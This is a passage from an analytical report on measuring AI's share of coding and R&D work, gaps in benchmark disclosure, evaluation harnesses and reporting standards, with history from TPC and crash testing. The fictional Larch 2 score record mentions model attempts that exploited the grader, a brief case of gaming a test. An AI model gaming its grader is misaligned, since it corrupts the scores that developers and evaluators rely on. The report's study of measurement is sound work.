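In 2024, Google's engineers published a formula for an earlier figure. They divided the number of characters programmers accepted from AI suggestions by the sum of those characters and the ones people typed, excluding pasted text. The formula suits a tool that completes a line as someone types but suits an agent that writes whole files poorly, so Google has probably had to change it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites Alphabet, Google's parent company, for a share of 50%. It is unclear whether Google used the same definition throughout the rise from 50% to 75%.

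Anthropic deserves some credit for explaining its number in a footnote. Its denominator includes auto-generated code, which ordinary software, rather than Claude or a person, produces from templates. If 80% of merged lines came from Claude, 10% from such tools and 10% from people, Claude's share of the lines written by either Claude or people would be 89%. Anthropic's two figures could therefore describe the same code. News coverage dropped the distinction, and The Decoder put "over 90%" in its headline.

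The choice of projects matters as much. In January 2026, *Fortune* (2026) reported that Boris Cherny of Anthropic no longer wrote any of his own code, that AI wrote about 90% of the code for the company's programming tool, and that the company-wide figure was between 70% and 90%. These figures can all be true because each covers a different set of code. *Fortune* also cites a third-party study in *Science* that found AI wrote about 29% of US functions in the Python language on the code-sharing site GitHub. A function is a named block of code of any length, so this figure uses a different unit from Anthropic's and covers a different group of programmers.

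Suppose a hypothetical company produces the following code in one week.

| Lines of code | Written by AI | Typed by people | Auto-generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged to production | 6,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Scripts and experiments | 11,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

AI wrote 6,000 of the 10,000 lines merged, or 60%. Without the auto-generated lines, its share is 6,000 of 8,000, or 75%. With scripts and experiments added, it is 17,000 of 20,000, or 85%. The company could publish any of the three as "the share of our code written by AI". Letting agents write more throwaway experiments would raise the last figure without changing the company's product.

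Anthropic's figures are also a little hard to reconcile. The company says that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. An engineer who merged 100 lines a day in 2024, nearly all of them without Claude, would now merge 800. If Claude wrote 80% of those, the other 160 would still exceed the original 100, although engineers supposedly type much less now. The excess could come from auto-generated code or gaps in attribution, both of which Anthropic mentions, or from a difference between the typical engineer and the company as a whole.

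A high share also does not mean an equally large gain in productivity. If AI wrote 90% of a fixed amount of code without taking any of people's time, they would have a tenth as much left to write, and one might expect a tenfold gain. In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, Redwood Research doubted in 2025 that the company had reached 90%. It guessed that even at that level engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to write a lot of code of very low value. Anthropic itself calls the eightfold rise in lines "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain.

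### Research that Claude "leads"

Because lines of code cover only part of what an AI company does, Anthropic introduced an R&D Automation Index in September 2026 to estimate how much of its AI research and development is done by AI. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of work under close human direction. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that at AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

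Claude's share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. "Leads" is a generous word for AL4, since a person still sets the task and supervises it. A headline saying that Claude leads a quarter of Anthropic's research would probably make readers think Claude chooses the research direction, which the definition does not require.

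The jump from under 1% to 26% could also reflect a modest improvement in Claude rather than a 26-fold increase in usefulness, because the share above any fixed line can rise sharply when many tasks sit just below it. For example, if Claude could do most of a certain kind of task in February but needed close direction for one step, a small improvement in that step would move all such tasks from AL3 to AL4. The full distribution over the six levels for each month would show whether this happened.

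The share also depends on how tasks are weighted. In a hypothetical list of 100 tasks, Claude leads 26 that would each take a person two hours, and people lead the other 74, which take eight hours each. Claude's share is 26% by number of tasks and 8% by working time. Weighting by importance would give another figure and require someone to judge how important each task is.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that Anthropic built the index from internal records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to rate the work. A model may overrate work by a similar model, or rely on an engineer's optimistic summary of what Claude did. The low February figure gives some reassurance, because a rater that wrongly rated one in ten ordinary tasks as AL4 would have reported about 10% even if Claude had led none of them. But there may have been fewer borderline tasks in February,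 so the error rate could have grown along with the share.

Business Today reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method. Anthropic hopes that other companies will publish similar figures, and Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, suggests that they could reproduce the method with third-party validation. Until companies use the same task list, weighting and rater, 26% at Anthropic and 26% elsewhere could describe quite different amounts of automation. For now, the index is more useful for tracking Anthropic over time than for comparing companies, provided that Anthropic keeps the rules fixed.

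### Felt and measured speed

Companies also ask their staff how much AI helps them. In a 2025 randomised trial, METR tested how far such answers can be trusted. Sixteen experienced developers supplied 246 real tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI tools.

Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. Afterwards, when some had completed dozens of tasks, they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. At that rate, a task that would take 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it, but the developers believed it had taken 80.

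The trial was small and used tools from early 2025, so the slowdown is poor evidence about current tools. METR began a larger experiment in August 2025. Its *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) lists the new data under work on measuring how AI accelerates research. In this experiment, developers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

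METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. The tasks on which AI helped most were therefore the most likely to be missing, and random assignment cannot correct for tasks that were never submitted.

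The gap between perceived and measured effects is the more durable result, and it bears on Anthropic's surveys. In March 2026 the company polled 130 research staff, and the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as they would without AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower and cites METR's research as one reason. Applying METR's gap as a fixed discount would not correct the estimate, because METR's developers had different tools, tasks and habits.

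The same fourfold estimate can also support very different conclusions about AI progress, because progress depends on computing power and ideas as well as on how fast people work. Anthropic claimed that doubling the overall pace of progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets this as a gain of about 40 times and guesses that about five times would be enough to double the pace.

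In November, METR published an outside estimate, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It drew on internal data and staff interviews, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. This fits Redwood's conversion better than Anthropic's, but the range is wide and the staff poll was seven months old by then.

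Small surveys have simpler faults too. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not replace junior researchers, based mainly on the answers of 16 employees. Even if 16 people chosen at random all say no, up to 17% of their colleagues might say yes, at the 95% confidence level. METR (2026) criticised the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing reply as a no. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence.

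### Changing a question without losing the series

Statistical agencies have long had to change their survey questions while keeping results comparable over time. The Census Bureau publishes its questionnaires, so anyone can read the questions firms answered. According to its *Non-Substantive Change Request*, the bureau finished its longer set of AI questions only after cognitive testing, in which researchers ask people how they understand a question. Such testing can catch a phrase like "goods or services" that means different things to a bakery and a software company.

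The Bureau could have measured the effect of the new wording directly by asking a random half of firms the old question and the other half the new one for a few rounds. With 10,000 replies to each version, the standard error of the difference would have been only about half a percentage point. The actual before-and-after comparison also includes six weeks of growth and any effect of the longer set of AI questions, which started on the same day as the new wording.

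Without an overlap between the old and new series, nobody can extend the new one backwards with much confidence. Adding 7.3 points to every old figure gives 11.0% for September 2023, while multiplying every old figure by 1.73 gives 6.4%. AI use for any business function therefore grew either 1.6-fold or 2.7-fold by November 2025, depending on the method. Both methods fit the autumn of 2025 exactly, and choosing between them would require earlier answers to the new question, which the Bureau did not collect. An overlap in 2025 would not have settled this fully, but it would have shown whether the effect varied with firm size or industry, which would make a backward estimate much safer.

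When two series cannot be joined, a chart should show the gap between them. Poleg's *Old/New* plots the two Census wordings as separate series and warns readers not to treat the jump between them as growth in adoption. Showing the gap takes no extra work and prevents the most common mistake.

AI companies could do better than the Bureau here because they keep the underlying records. The Bureau cannot go back to 2023 and ask firms the new question, but Google can apply its current definition to the code it wrote in 2024, and Anthropic can use its newest rater to rescore February's work alongside August's.

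## What evaluation reports omit, and the standards meant to fix it

A reader can adjust a score for missing tasks, extra attempts or a different harness only if the evaluator has published those details. Recent audits have found that most published results lack them, though it is less clear who left them out.

### An audit of 102,000 results

In *EVALUATION CARDS*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, as they stood in June. They took the results from a public database, presented in *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026), rather than from the original reports. Contributors fill this database by copying results from leaderboards and papers and by converting the logs of testing programs. Reuel and colleagues wrote software that matches different names for the same model or benchmark and then checks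 which details come with each result.

For most benchmarks, they checked for only two of the details needed to re-run a test, the temperature and the maximum reply length. For agent tests, they also checked for the harness, the evaluation plan and the evaluation's limits. These requirements are minimal and do not include the prompt. Still, of 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a metric, 48,698 (96.5%) lacked at least one required detail. At least 93% of all the combinations had neither a temperature nor a maximum length, and every agent result lacked both the plan and the limits.

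The database had results from both the developer and an independent tester for 180 model-benchmark pairs. On average, the developers' entries contained 0.0% of the basic details, while the independent testers' entries contained 16.6%.

Readers can seldom check one source against another, because 98.2% of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party, usually not the developer. Developers were the only source for 15.1% of results on agent benchmarks, 12.5% on general ones and 0.8% on safety ones. The safety figure probably understates developers' share across the field, since they run many safety tests on private sets of requests that may never reach a public database.

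Reuel and colleagues also scored how well each benchmark itself is documented, using 28 fields. The median was 10.7%, or three of the 28 fields. It is this low mainly because most of the fields come from summary cards that another program generates, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a card yet. Among the benchmarks with results for GPT-5, those with a card scored 93% and the rest 11%.

### Why disagreement is both 7.2% and 51.9%

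Reuel and colleagues report two rates of disagreement for cases where several parties tested the same model on the same benchmark, 7.2% and 51.9%. They present the two figures as equivalent, but the denominators are different.

| What is counted | Total | With a large gap | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-benchmark pairs with results from several parties | about 900 | about 65 | 7.2% |
| Groups of scores from several organisations for the same model, benchmark and metric | 181 | 94 | 51.9% |

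Each of the 181 groups belongs to one pair, so the software could compare scores for at most 181 of the roughly 900 pairs. The other pairs apparently count as agreeing in the 7.2% figure, even though the software did not compare their scores. One likely reason it could compare so few is that the database keeps metrics with different names separate. HELM, Stanford's testing program, calls its metric for the MMLU-Pro benchmark "COT correct", while other testers may call theirs "accuracy", and the software would not compare the two.

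If this reading is right, the true rate of disagreement among comparable pairs is much nearer the higher figure. The 94 groups with a large gap belong to about 65 pairs, and the other 87 groups add at most 87 more pairs. So at least 65 of 152 comparable pairs, or about 43%, would disagree.

Some of these disagreements may come from mismatched names. Reuel and colleagues checked 200 random names of each type and found that the software had correctly matched 98.3% of models, 86.7% of metrics and 77.4% of benchmarks. If the errors are independent, all three matches are right for about 66% of results, although the software probably does better on the popular names that account for most of the data. One of their examples of disagreement is Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, where Hugging Face reported 20.9% and the testing organisation Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes,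 so the two scores could easily be for different models.

The threshold for a large gap also causes errors. Reuel and colleagues flag two scores that differ by more than 5% of the metric's range, which is 5 points for a percentage, and they acknowledge that this ignores sampling error. On GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, two runs of a model that averages 77% would differ by more than 5 points about 15% of the time by chance. On MMLU, which has about 16,000 questions, a 4-point gap between scores near 80% is about nine standard errors, but the software would not flag it. It also would not flag scores of 94% and 98%, although one model makes three times as many mistakes as the other.

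A better rule would flag any gap larger than twice its standard error and show the size of the gap. Applying this rule requires knowing the number of questions behind each score. Batzner and colleagues report that only 30% of entries include that number, averaged over the 31 formats in which results reach the database.

### Gaps in the database and gaps in the reports

A field in the database may be empty even though the original report included the detail. Using the same averaging method, only 3% of entries include the model's licence and 3% include its number of parameters. Developers of open models publish both, so contributors must often have left out available information.

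The 0.0% for developers looks like a similar effect. With two basic details for each of 180 pairs, a single recorded detail would have raised the average to about 0.3%, so there were probably none. Yet at least one developer has published such a setting, since OpenAI's public testing program, simple-evals, comes with a default temperature. An independent tester who submits converted logs may pass on the settings automatically, while someone who copies a table from a developer's announcement omits the footnotes. The contrast between 0.0% and 16.6% is therefore weak evidence that developers disclose less than independent testers.

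Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *EvalCards* because they searched the original technical reports, model cards, announcements and code for three models. The table counts the capability scores for which they could identify the metric.

| Model | Capability scores | Metric identified |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1124-7B-Instruct | 9 | 9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 11 | 5 |
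| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 13 | 0 |

Dhar and colleagues could not establish the prompting method for any of Gemini's scores. For OLMo, an open model, the information existed, but they often had to find it in the cited papers and on the benchmarks' websites. OLMo's developers also reported safety as one average over six datasets, which could conceal a poor result on any one of them. The announcement for Qwen3 mentioned training in 119 languages but did not identify which ones its developers had tested. Dhar and colleagues had to work that out from the benchmarks, and they listed 63.

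Three models are too few to estimate a general rate, but they show both problems. Some details are missing altogether, and others are so scattered that a program or a hurried contributor would miss them. Reuel and colleagues could estimate the share of details that were really missing to within about seven percentage points by drawing 200 flagged results at random and checking the original reports by hand.

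Audits of research papers have found a similar mixture. *AGENT-O* (2026) scores 279 papers on AI agents for healthcare. Of the papers to which the category applies, 78.1% gave incomplete information on provenance and reproducibility, with 68% giving some and 10% giving none. The papers reported their evaluations more fully, with 25.8% incomplete.

In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) began with two reports of the same model's score on SWE-bench Verified that differed by about ten points. They spent an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code and still could not tell which number to cite. They then scored disclosure in the papers that introduced eight agent benchmarks and four older question-and-answer or programming benchmarks. Each paper received 0, 0.5 or 1 in each of five fields: the benchmark's identity, the harness,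 the model's settings, the cost and a breakdown of failures.

The agent papers averaged 0.38 and the older ones 0.66. None of the eight agent papers reported the cost of running the models. None identified the exact software image in which the agents worked, which matters because the image behind a name such as "latest" can change. Only two of the twelve papers fully disclosed the model's settings.

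One auditor did all the scoring in a single pass, and several scores could have been different. The paper on SWE-bench received 0 for its harness because it describes a procedure but no agent software. If Moghadasi and Ghaderi had marked the field as not applicable, the paper's average would have risen by a quarter. For two other papers, an online conversion failed, so the auditor relied on the abstract and the code repository. Some details marked absent may have been in the full text.

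Still, changing a few disputed scores would not close the gap. Raising one field of one agent paper by half a point lifts the group's average by only 0.0125, so it would take about 22 such changes. The harness field, which suits agent tests better than older ones, does not explain the gap either. Even if every agent paper had scored 0 on that field, dropping it would raise their average only to about 0.48. The audit covers the papers that introduced benchmarks, not developers' announcements, so it is better evidence about researchers' habits than about companies.

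### What each standard would record

Several documents now list what evaluators should record or publish, and they differ in form as well as content. Every Eval Ever is a data format for storing results from any source. EvalCards, proposed by Dhar and colleagues, is a short summary for readers. Evaluation Cards is a later, separate project that cites EvalCards, and Dhar contributed to both. STREAM is a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. NIST published an initial public draft of its guidance on automated benchmark tests, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026. The International Network's guidance of July 2026 builds on NIST AI 800-2 and links to the January draft, which suggests that NIST had not finished a later version by then. OpenAI's playbook, from May, is one developer's advice to independent testers.

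| Document | Settings and details to record | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Every Eval Ever | Tester, model, host, sampling settings, meaning and range of the metric; results for each task are optional | Only partial support for images and audio, votes on human preference, and groups of agents |
| EvalCards | Kinds of input and output, languages tested, metric and prompting method for each score, safety results, outside risk assessments | Cost, speed and environmental impact, which later versions may add |
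| STREAM | Details to accompany chemical and biological tests | A format for data from individual runs; descriptions of benchmarks |
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Settings for generating and scoring answers; design of agent harnesses and test environments | Tests other than automated benchmarks |
| International Network | Sampling settings, reasoning effort, host, safeguards, number of trials and how to combine them, versions of model and code, full logs | Agent tests, attacks on safeguards, models' tendencies, studies of how much AI helps people, interpretation of results |
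| OpenAI | The claim, the tasks, model, reasoning setting, tools, harness, safeguards, budget, elicitation and checks for validity | Tests of misalignment and of models' tendencies; details that must stay confidential |

The entry for STREAM's scope follows Reuel and colleagues' comparison of reporting tools. None of these documents is binding, and Every Eval Ever requires very few of its fields. Batzner and colleagues chose this so that the database could accept old results with missing settings, but it means that a result can satisfy the format and still be impossible to compare with another.

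Recording what a metric means helps prevent misleading comparisons. Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, depends on whether one averages the error over tokens or words. Batzner and colleagues show that the same error for Llama-2-7B gives a perplexity of 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word. An older model, OPT-6.7B, has a perplexity of 10.86 per token. Someone who compared that with Llama-2-7B's per-word figure would find a gap of about 2, when the per-token gap is more than 5.

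Settings alone may also not be enough to reproduce a result. When Batzner and colleagues re-ran tests from HELM, one test used different examples than it had in the official run, despite identical settings, because a change in another program had reordered the rows of data. In another test, the official record for a model called Pythia contained empty answers with scores of zero, while the new run produced real answers. The researchers found both faults by comparing answers one at a time, which is a strong argument for publishing the results for each question as well as the total.

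The International Network's list is the most detailed for question-and-answer tests. The Network recommends that evaluators record the settings they tried and rejected as well as the final ones, which would expose much of the selective reporting that inflates scores. It also recommends that they check whether early results roughly match the developer's published ones, and investigate large discrepancies, in order to detect a faulty host. This is sensible debugging, but an evaluator who looks for faults only when a score falls short of the developer's will tend to correct errors that lower scores and miss those that raise them. Independent scores would then drift towards the self-reported ones they are supposed to check. Recording every correction and its effect would let readers see whether this had happened.

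OpenAI's list is the most useful in the table for agent tests because it covers turns, tokens, attempts, time and cost. OpenAI also asks for checks on cheating, refusals and contamination, including how confirmed cases affected the score. But neither OpenAI nor the Network specifies how to score a request that never gets a reply, a choice that can change a result by many points when the host is unreliable.

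### A shared harness or the best one for each model

Even with full disclosure, evaluators still have to choose between a shared harness, which may suit one model badly, and a harness tuned to each model, which produces scores for the model and harness together.

OpenAI proposes choosing the evaluation method according to the claim. To show that a system can do something, an evaluator should use the strongest setup that a capable user could reasonably build. To show that one system outperforms another, the evaluator should keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed, and use either one shared harness or a set of standard harnesses chosen in advance. To show that safeguards hold, the evaluator should mount the strongest credible attack for the relevant kind of adversary, with a realistic budget, because an unlimited one would exaggerate the danger. If each system is tested in its own optimised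 setup, the report should label the result as a comparison of systems.

The Network's approach instead is to grade every model the same way but allow more freedom in the prompts and settings that generate the answers. This is a good default because grading two models by different rules has no benefit. But the same grader can make more mistakes on one model's answers than on another's, so evaluators need to check its errors separately for each model.

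A fixed budget is ambiguous too, because it can limit either tokens or spending. Suppose one model costs $10 per million tokens and another costs $2.50. If each is limited to 10 million tokens, the first can cost $100 and the second only $25. If each is limited to $100, the cheaper model gets four times as many tokens. An equal token limit is better for comparing the models' abilities, while a buyer would find an equal spending limit more useful.

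Tuning also reduces the number of questions available for testing. An evaluator who adjusts the prompt until the score on a benchmark stops rising has partly fitted the prompt to those questions. As a rule of thumb, the Network therefore recommends tuning on 70% to 80% of the questions and reporting the score on the rest. On GPQA Diamond, this would leave only about 40 to 60 questions for the reported score. At a score of 77%, the standard error would rise from 3 points to between 5 and 7, which is larger than most of the differences an evaluator would hope to detect. Tuning this way is practical only for large benchmarks or when a separate set of similar questions is available.

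One remedy is to publish both scores. The hypothetical results below show how much this helps, assuming a benchmark large enough that chance has a negligible effect.

| Harness | Model X | Model Y | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared harness 1 | 60% | 55% | X by 5 points |
| Shared harness 2 | 58% | 61% | Y by 3 points |
| Each developer's own | 66% | 72% | Y by 6 points |

If an evaluator publishes both the first and last rows, readers learn much more than they would from either alone. They can see that X does better in one neutral harness, that customers who use the developers' own tools will get more from Y, and that Y gains 17 points from its own harness while X gains 6. But the evaluator could just as well have picked the second neutral harness, and Y would then have led in both rows. OpenAI's suggestion of using a fixed set of harnesses makes the result depend less on that choice.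 Y leads 61% to 60% on each model's best shared result, and X leads 59% to 58% on the average, so it is fair to conclude that the models are about equal in shared software.

The scores in the last row also depend on how much each developer tuned its harness. If Y's developer tried 200 versions and X's tried ten, some of Y's lead may come from tuning that X's developer could still do. Developers should report the number of versions they tried and the time they spent alongside a tuned score, although neither figure measures their skill at tuning.

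OpenAI applies a version of this remedy to its own models by asking independent testers to run at least a baseline in Codex, its programming tool, so that they don't judge a model only in a bare interface that few customers use. If every developer made the same request, each model would have a realistic minimum score, but those scores couldn't be used to rank the models because they would come from different harnesses. OpenAI also suggests Codex's open-source version as a shared harness for comparing programming agents. Rivals might fairly object that a company's models are likely to work best in its own software. Using a set of harnesses from several developers would address that objection.

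Reporting two scores helps only if each score is always labeled with its harness and the models being compared have scores from the same harness. Otherwise readers confuse the scores, as they did with GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3. Testing every model twice is also expensive when a single run can cost tens of thousands of dollars.

A ranking should give the shared-harness score first, preferably from more than one harness, with the tuned score beside it. An evaluation of dangerous abilities should give the tuned score first and then the shared-harness score, because a weak harness could make a model look harmless when a determined user would find that it isn't.

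### A complete record for one score

Suppose the developer of a fictional model, Larch 2, announces that the model solves 70.0% of Mend-400, a fictional benchmark of 400 software repairs. The record below combines the most useful items from the six documents with the scoring rules they don't specify.

| Item | Entry | What readers can check |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Larch 2 outperforms Larch 1 in a shared harness | Whether the method suits the claim |
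| Tester and date | The developer, 21 to 23 September 2026 | Who had an interest in the result |
| Model | Version of 14 September, high reasoning effort, as sold | Whether customers get the model tested |
| Access | Developer's own interface, usual safeguards on | Whether a host or a filter affected the score |
| Benchmark | Version 1.2 of the tasks and of the grader | Whether two testers used the same test |
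| Tasks | 392 ran; 8 did not install and count as failures | The effect of missing tasks, at most 2 points |
| Harness | Open-source, with exact code version and software image; command line and editor, no internet | Whether a rival had the same tools |
| Prompt and sampling | Full text published; temperature 1; replies of up to 32,000 tokens | Whether others can repeat the run |
| Budget per attempt | 2 million tokens, 200 steps, 2 hours | Whether a rival had more room to work |
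| Runs | Three, with 276, 280 and 284 tasks solved | Whether the developer picked the best run |
| Combining runs | Mean of single attempts | Whether the score is really pass@k |
| Lost requests and refusals | Two and three per run, counted as failures | How much either lowers the score |
| Cheating | Staff reviewed all successes; four attempts per run exploited the grader and count as failures | The score under another rule |
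| Contamination | Tasks were public before training ended | Whether the model may have seen the answers |
| Standard error | 2.1 points | Whether a gap could be due to chance |
| Cost | $3 per attempt, $4.20 per solved task | Value for money |
| Tuned score | 78% on 100 held-out tasks, compared with 72% in the shared harness; 40 versions tried on the other 300 | How much tuning adds, and after how much effort |
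| Detailed results | Outcome of every task in every run; logs available to outside testers | Where two testers' results diverge |

Most of this already exists in the logs of a well-run test. Reuel and colleagues note that evaluators have not widely adopted forms they must fill in by hand, so the testing software should produce the record automatically. Batzner and colleagues have written converters for three common testing programs. People would still have to add the claim, the review of cheating and the assessment of contamination.

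The record would settle several common disputes. Suppose a rival announces 73% on Mend-400, but leaves out the eight tasks that did not install and counts tasks solved by cheating as successes. Readers could rescore Larch 2 under the same rules without running either model again. It solves an average of 284 of 392 tasks, or 72.4%, which shrinks the rival's lead from 3 points to about half a point. The developer could also use the three published runs to answer an accusation that it had chosen its best result.

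If an independent tester got only 62%, the result for each task would help explain why. Failures concentrated in the longest tasks would point to a time limit or a slow host, while evenly spread failures would suggest a different model version or prompt. If the tester had used a narrower set of tasks, both sides could recalculate their scores on the tasks they shared.

People would still argue about contamination, because the record shows only that Larch 2 could have seen the answers. It also doesn't show whether Mend-400 resembles the repairs a customer needs, or whether the rival would have gained as much from 40 versions of its own harness. The developer wrote every entry itself, so a reader who suspects that it ran the test five times and reported only three runs would need the developer's logs to check.

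## Disclosure rules and outside checks

Makers of database software, computer hardware and cars also used to publish performance figures that nobody could compare. In each case an outside body eventually set rules and found a way to check compliance, and companies then looked for ways around the rules.

### Database speed

In the early 1980s, computer makers competed over whose system could process the most customer transactions per second. Many quoted TP1, a test from IBM that imitated withdrawals at cash machines. According to Shanley (1998), in *Origins of the TPC and the first 10 years*, TP1 was flawed because nobody supervised the testing and because it left out the network and the people using the machines, which made systems look faster than they would be in practice.

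In 1985 Jim Gray and 24 colleagues published a stricter test, DebitCredit. It included the network and the users, and required 95% of transactions to finish in under a second. Vendors also had to publish the price of the whole system, including five years of maintenance, next to its speed. But vendors dropped the requirements that slowed their systems down and still called the test DebitCredit, so the better definition achieved little by itself.

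Eight companies formed the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC) in August 1988. It published its first benchmark, TPC-A, in November 1989 and required every result to come with a full disclosure report containing the test data. Rivals read the reports and complained, but the TPC had no procedure for handling complaints, so it created one over the next two years. Under this procedure, a technical board investigates, the members vote, and a seriously non-compliant result comes off the official list.

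The disclosure rules had another gap. In April 1993 the Standish Group, a consulting firm, accused Oracle of adding an option to its database solely to inflate its TPC-A results. Oracle replied that it had followed the written rules, and Shanley grants that it had a point. The TPC never ruled on the case, but in September it banned "benchmark specials", meaning features whose main purpose is to improve benchmark results and which have no matching real-world use. Oracle withdrew all its results by October 1994 instead of testing the option against the new rule. The TPC also recognised that a misleading result does its damage before anyone can challenge it, so it began requiring a certified auditor to approve each result before publication.

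Vendors still learned to game the TPC-A benchmark. The best result rose from 33 transactions per second to 3,692, about 112-fold, but Shanley doubts that real performance improved that much. The earliest entries were barely tuned, and vendors copied each other's methods for running the test. Some of the gain was real, because the benchmark exposed faults that vendors then fixed.

The current policies, from TPC (2024), set fines of $500 to $2,000 for most major violations and up to $10,000 for repeat offenders. These sums are trivial for a computer company, so the real penalty is probably losing an official result, possibly with a press release explaining why. The policies also sensibly let a company keep a result with a small fault if it publishes an explanation within 30 days that quantifies the fault's effect. Anyone who adapts a TPC benchmark has to state that the results are not comparable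 with official ones.

The TPC even put the benchmark's letter into the unit, as tpsA or tpsB. In 1990 it approved TPC-B, which left out the network and terminals, and opponents feared that readers would confuse its "transactions per second" with TPC-A's. The first TPC-A result was 33 tpsA at $25,500 per tpsA, and the first TPC-B result was 103 tpsB at $4,167 per tpsB. Without the final letter, the second system would seem about three times as fast, at about a sixth of the price per unit of throughput.

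### AI hardware and crash tests

MLPerf is a set of AI hardware benchmarks from the industry consortium MLCommons. Its training benchmarks measure how long a system takes to train a model to a set quality. In the closed division, every entrant trains the same model and may change only certain settings, so differences in results come mostly from the hardware and its software. Entrants in the open division may also change the model. Entrants publish their code and review each other's entries before the results come out. As competitors, they have both the expertise and the motive to find faults. An entry that breaks the closed division's rules can be removed from that division.

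MLPerf entrants can still tune their software to the few models in the suite and skip tests that suit their chips badly. In their marketing, they can also convert a whole system's result into a speed per chip, which favours small systems because large clusters lose more time to communication.

Since 1997, Euro NCAP has crash-tested cars itself instead of leaving the measurements to manufacturers. It specifies the speeds, barriers and dummies, has laboratories carry out the crashes, and publishes a star rating. It can't fine anyone, but a poor rating reduces sales. Manufacturers first protested that no car could earn the top rating, but a Volvo earned it five months later.

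Euro NCAP keeps tightening its tests, so a rating means little without its year. The Fiat Punto earned five stars in 2005 and none in 2017, mainly because the tests had become much stricter. Car makers have also designed for the exact crash they expect in the test. In 2016 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which runs similar tests in the United States, took seven small SUVs with good ratings for a crash at the driver's front corner and crashed them at the passenger's front corner. Only one did well enough for a good rating. The institute then began rating the passenger side as well.

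### What the AI rules require

The TPC began requiring checks before publication eight years after Gray defined DebitCredit. Most AI rules define less than DebitCredit did. The table shows what each rule requires for the figures developers report, as of December 2026.

| Rule | Defines the figure | Requires publication | Has it checked | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Compute, through the Commission's guidelines | No, regulators get it on request | The Commission can investigate and test models | Duties apply, and the Commission can enforce them |
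| EU Code of Practice | Sets quality criteria for risk tests | Summaries, where needed | Outside evaluators, with exceptions | In use, voluntary |
| California SB 53 | Compute, briefly | Summaries of risk assessments | No | In force; first review of definitions due by 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Compute, in the same words | The same summaries, in machine-readable form | Yearly audit of compliance | Starts 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 |
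| California AB 1405 | No | No | Registers auditors but requires no audits | Signed; registration required from 2029 |

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document their training compute, training time and known or estimated energy use. Providers of models with systemic risk must also document their evaluation methods and results. Providers give this documentation to regulators on request, so two companies' totals could be fully comparable without the public seeing them. The Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access to a model to test it. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act is strongest on compute because compute has a detailed definition and a regulator can check the figures.

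The Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. It requires tests of systemic risk to have internal validity (the result is sound within the test), external validity (the result carries over to conditions outside the test) and reproducibility (others get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions). Evidence of reproducibility can include a successful re-run by a third party or the release of enough data and code to allow a re-run. Signatories also need independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. These are good criteria, but they apply to tests of systemic risk, so they usually don't cover a mathematics score in a launch announcement.

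The findings at the start of California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but the law requires large developers only to summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the extent of outside involvement. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in its analysis that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". A developer could probably comply by stating that its model stayed below an internal threshold, without giving a score.

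SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. An inflated programming score would rarely count as a statement about catastrophic risk, though general laws against deceptive advertising might cover it.

The yearly review in SB 53 could improve the definition of compute. California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers. It must consider whether developers can tell before training starts that a model will qualify, and whether outsiders can verify that it does. Since the definition of a frontier model includes a rule for counting compute, the department could propose a more precise rule. But it can only make recommendations to the Legislature, and the review does not cover evaluation results.

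### Audits in Illinois and auditors in California

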